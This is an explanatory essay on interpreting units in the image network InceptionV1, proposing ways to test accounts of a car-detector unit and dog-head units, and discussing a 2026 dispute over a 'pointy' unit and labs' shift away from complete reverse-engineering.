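Predicting activations is the most basic requirement. The curve account does this even for shapes that aren't curves. If a unit adds up matches along an arc, two straight lines that meet at an angle should excite it when either line lies along the arc, and most strongly when both nearly do. Drawn angles produced this pattern, with two bands of activation that were strongest where the bands met. The car account predicts only that a car should excite 4c:447 more than the same parts with the wheels on top. Without the unit's bias and the typical strength of each input, it can't predict whether the rearranged car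 will make the unit fire at all. The dog-head account has the same limitation.

A good account should also identify pictures that the unit will get wrong. According to the car account, 4c:447 should respond poorly to an overturned car. It should also respond at least somewhat to a bicycle leaning against a wall below a window, unless it needs evidence of a car body. Both predictions are easy to check. If the bicycle had no effect, the most likely explanation would be either that the "wheels" unit responds to the lower part of a car rather than to wheels in general, or that 4c:447 needs its other inputs. For the head-with-neck units, a useful test picture would be a dog looking back over its shoulder.

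A recent dispute about a different unit shows why such pictures are valuable. The Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes an essay that Cammarata, now at the startup Goodfire, published on 15 October 2026. He re-examined a unit that fires for foxes' faces and the fronts of cars, apparently 4e:55 or one much like it, and concluded that it responds to pointiness. It also fires for pool tables and cats' faces, but not for a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

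This contradicts the article he co-wrote in 2020, which used 4e:55 as an example of a unit whose meanings have nothing in common. "Pointy" improves on a list of unrelated objects because it implies that some animal faces won't excite the unit, but it is vague enough to fit many pictures after the fact. A fairer test would have people rate new photographs for pointiness before anyone recorded the unit's response. In *I Can See Everything*, a review of the essay and the reactions to it, Zvi Mowshowitz considers the work important but overstated in some respects.

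If Cammarata is right about such units, the last part of the car account may need revision too. The dog detectors that receive input from 4c:447 might respond to some shape that dogs and cars share, in which case the network wouldn't be storing an unrelated car feature in them. Nobody appears to have tested this for these units in mixed4d.

Olah and colleagues themselves proposed editing weights as a test. Turning all the kernels of 4c:447 upside down would make it respond to inverted patterns of activity in mixed4b under any account, because this follows from the arithmetic. A more informative edit would turn over only the weights from the windows, wheels and car-body units and leave the other 509 inputs alone. If those three supply the layout, the unit should now prefer wheels above windows. If it still prefers ordinary cars, the layout comes mostly from inputs outside the account. The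 equivalent for the dog heads would be to swap left and right in the weights from 4a:222 and 4a:308 to a head-with-neck unit, which should then prefer a head on the wrong side of the neck.

Comparing an account with alternatives would show whether its details make it more accurate. One alternative to the 16-number detector takes the same three inputs but ignores position, so it has only four numbers, a weight for each input and a bias. Suppose the 16-number detector correlates at 0.80 with 4c:447 on new photographs of cars and similar objects. If the simpler one reaches 0.78, "windows, wheels and bodywork nearby" describes the unit almost as well, and the arrangement adds little. If it reaches only 0.50, the arrangement is a real part of the explanation. A third detector could use three other car-related inputs, such as units for headlights, shiny surfaces and roads.

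The object accounts are weakest on the connections they leave out. The curve account also leaves out many weights, but the hand-written network reproduces much of what the curve detectors do without them, and its trouble with colour and texture suggests what some of them are for. There is no similar result for 4c:447 or the dog-head units, so their omitted inputs could be noise, refine the response or supply most of it. The Hindustan Times reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind made a related objection to Cammarata's essay, saying that researchers may be able to make sense of some of what a unit does and still find it very hard to guarantee that the picture is complete.

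### The retreat from complete accounts

Researchers at leading laboratories have since become less interested in completeness. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) says that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by dividing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. This has proven difficult, and the team now favours work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team made a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier.

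Those decisions concern language models vastly larger than InceptionV1, and Anthropic's reasons included urgent problems with such models. They are weak evidence that nobody could complete the account of a car detector, but they help explain why nobody has. Work on the curve detectors was expected to take a week and took months, and tracing a car detector back to the pixels would take longer. The last step into 4c:447 is a much smaller job, because fitting and testing 16 numbers requires only the trained network and a few thousand photographs.
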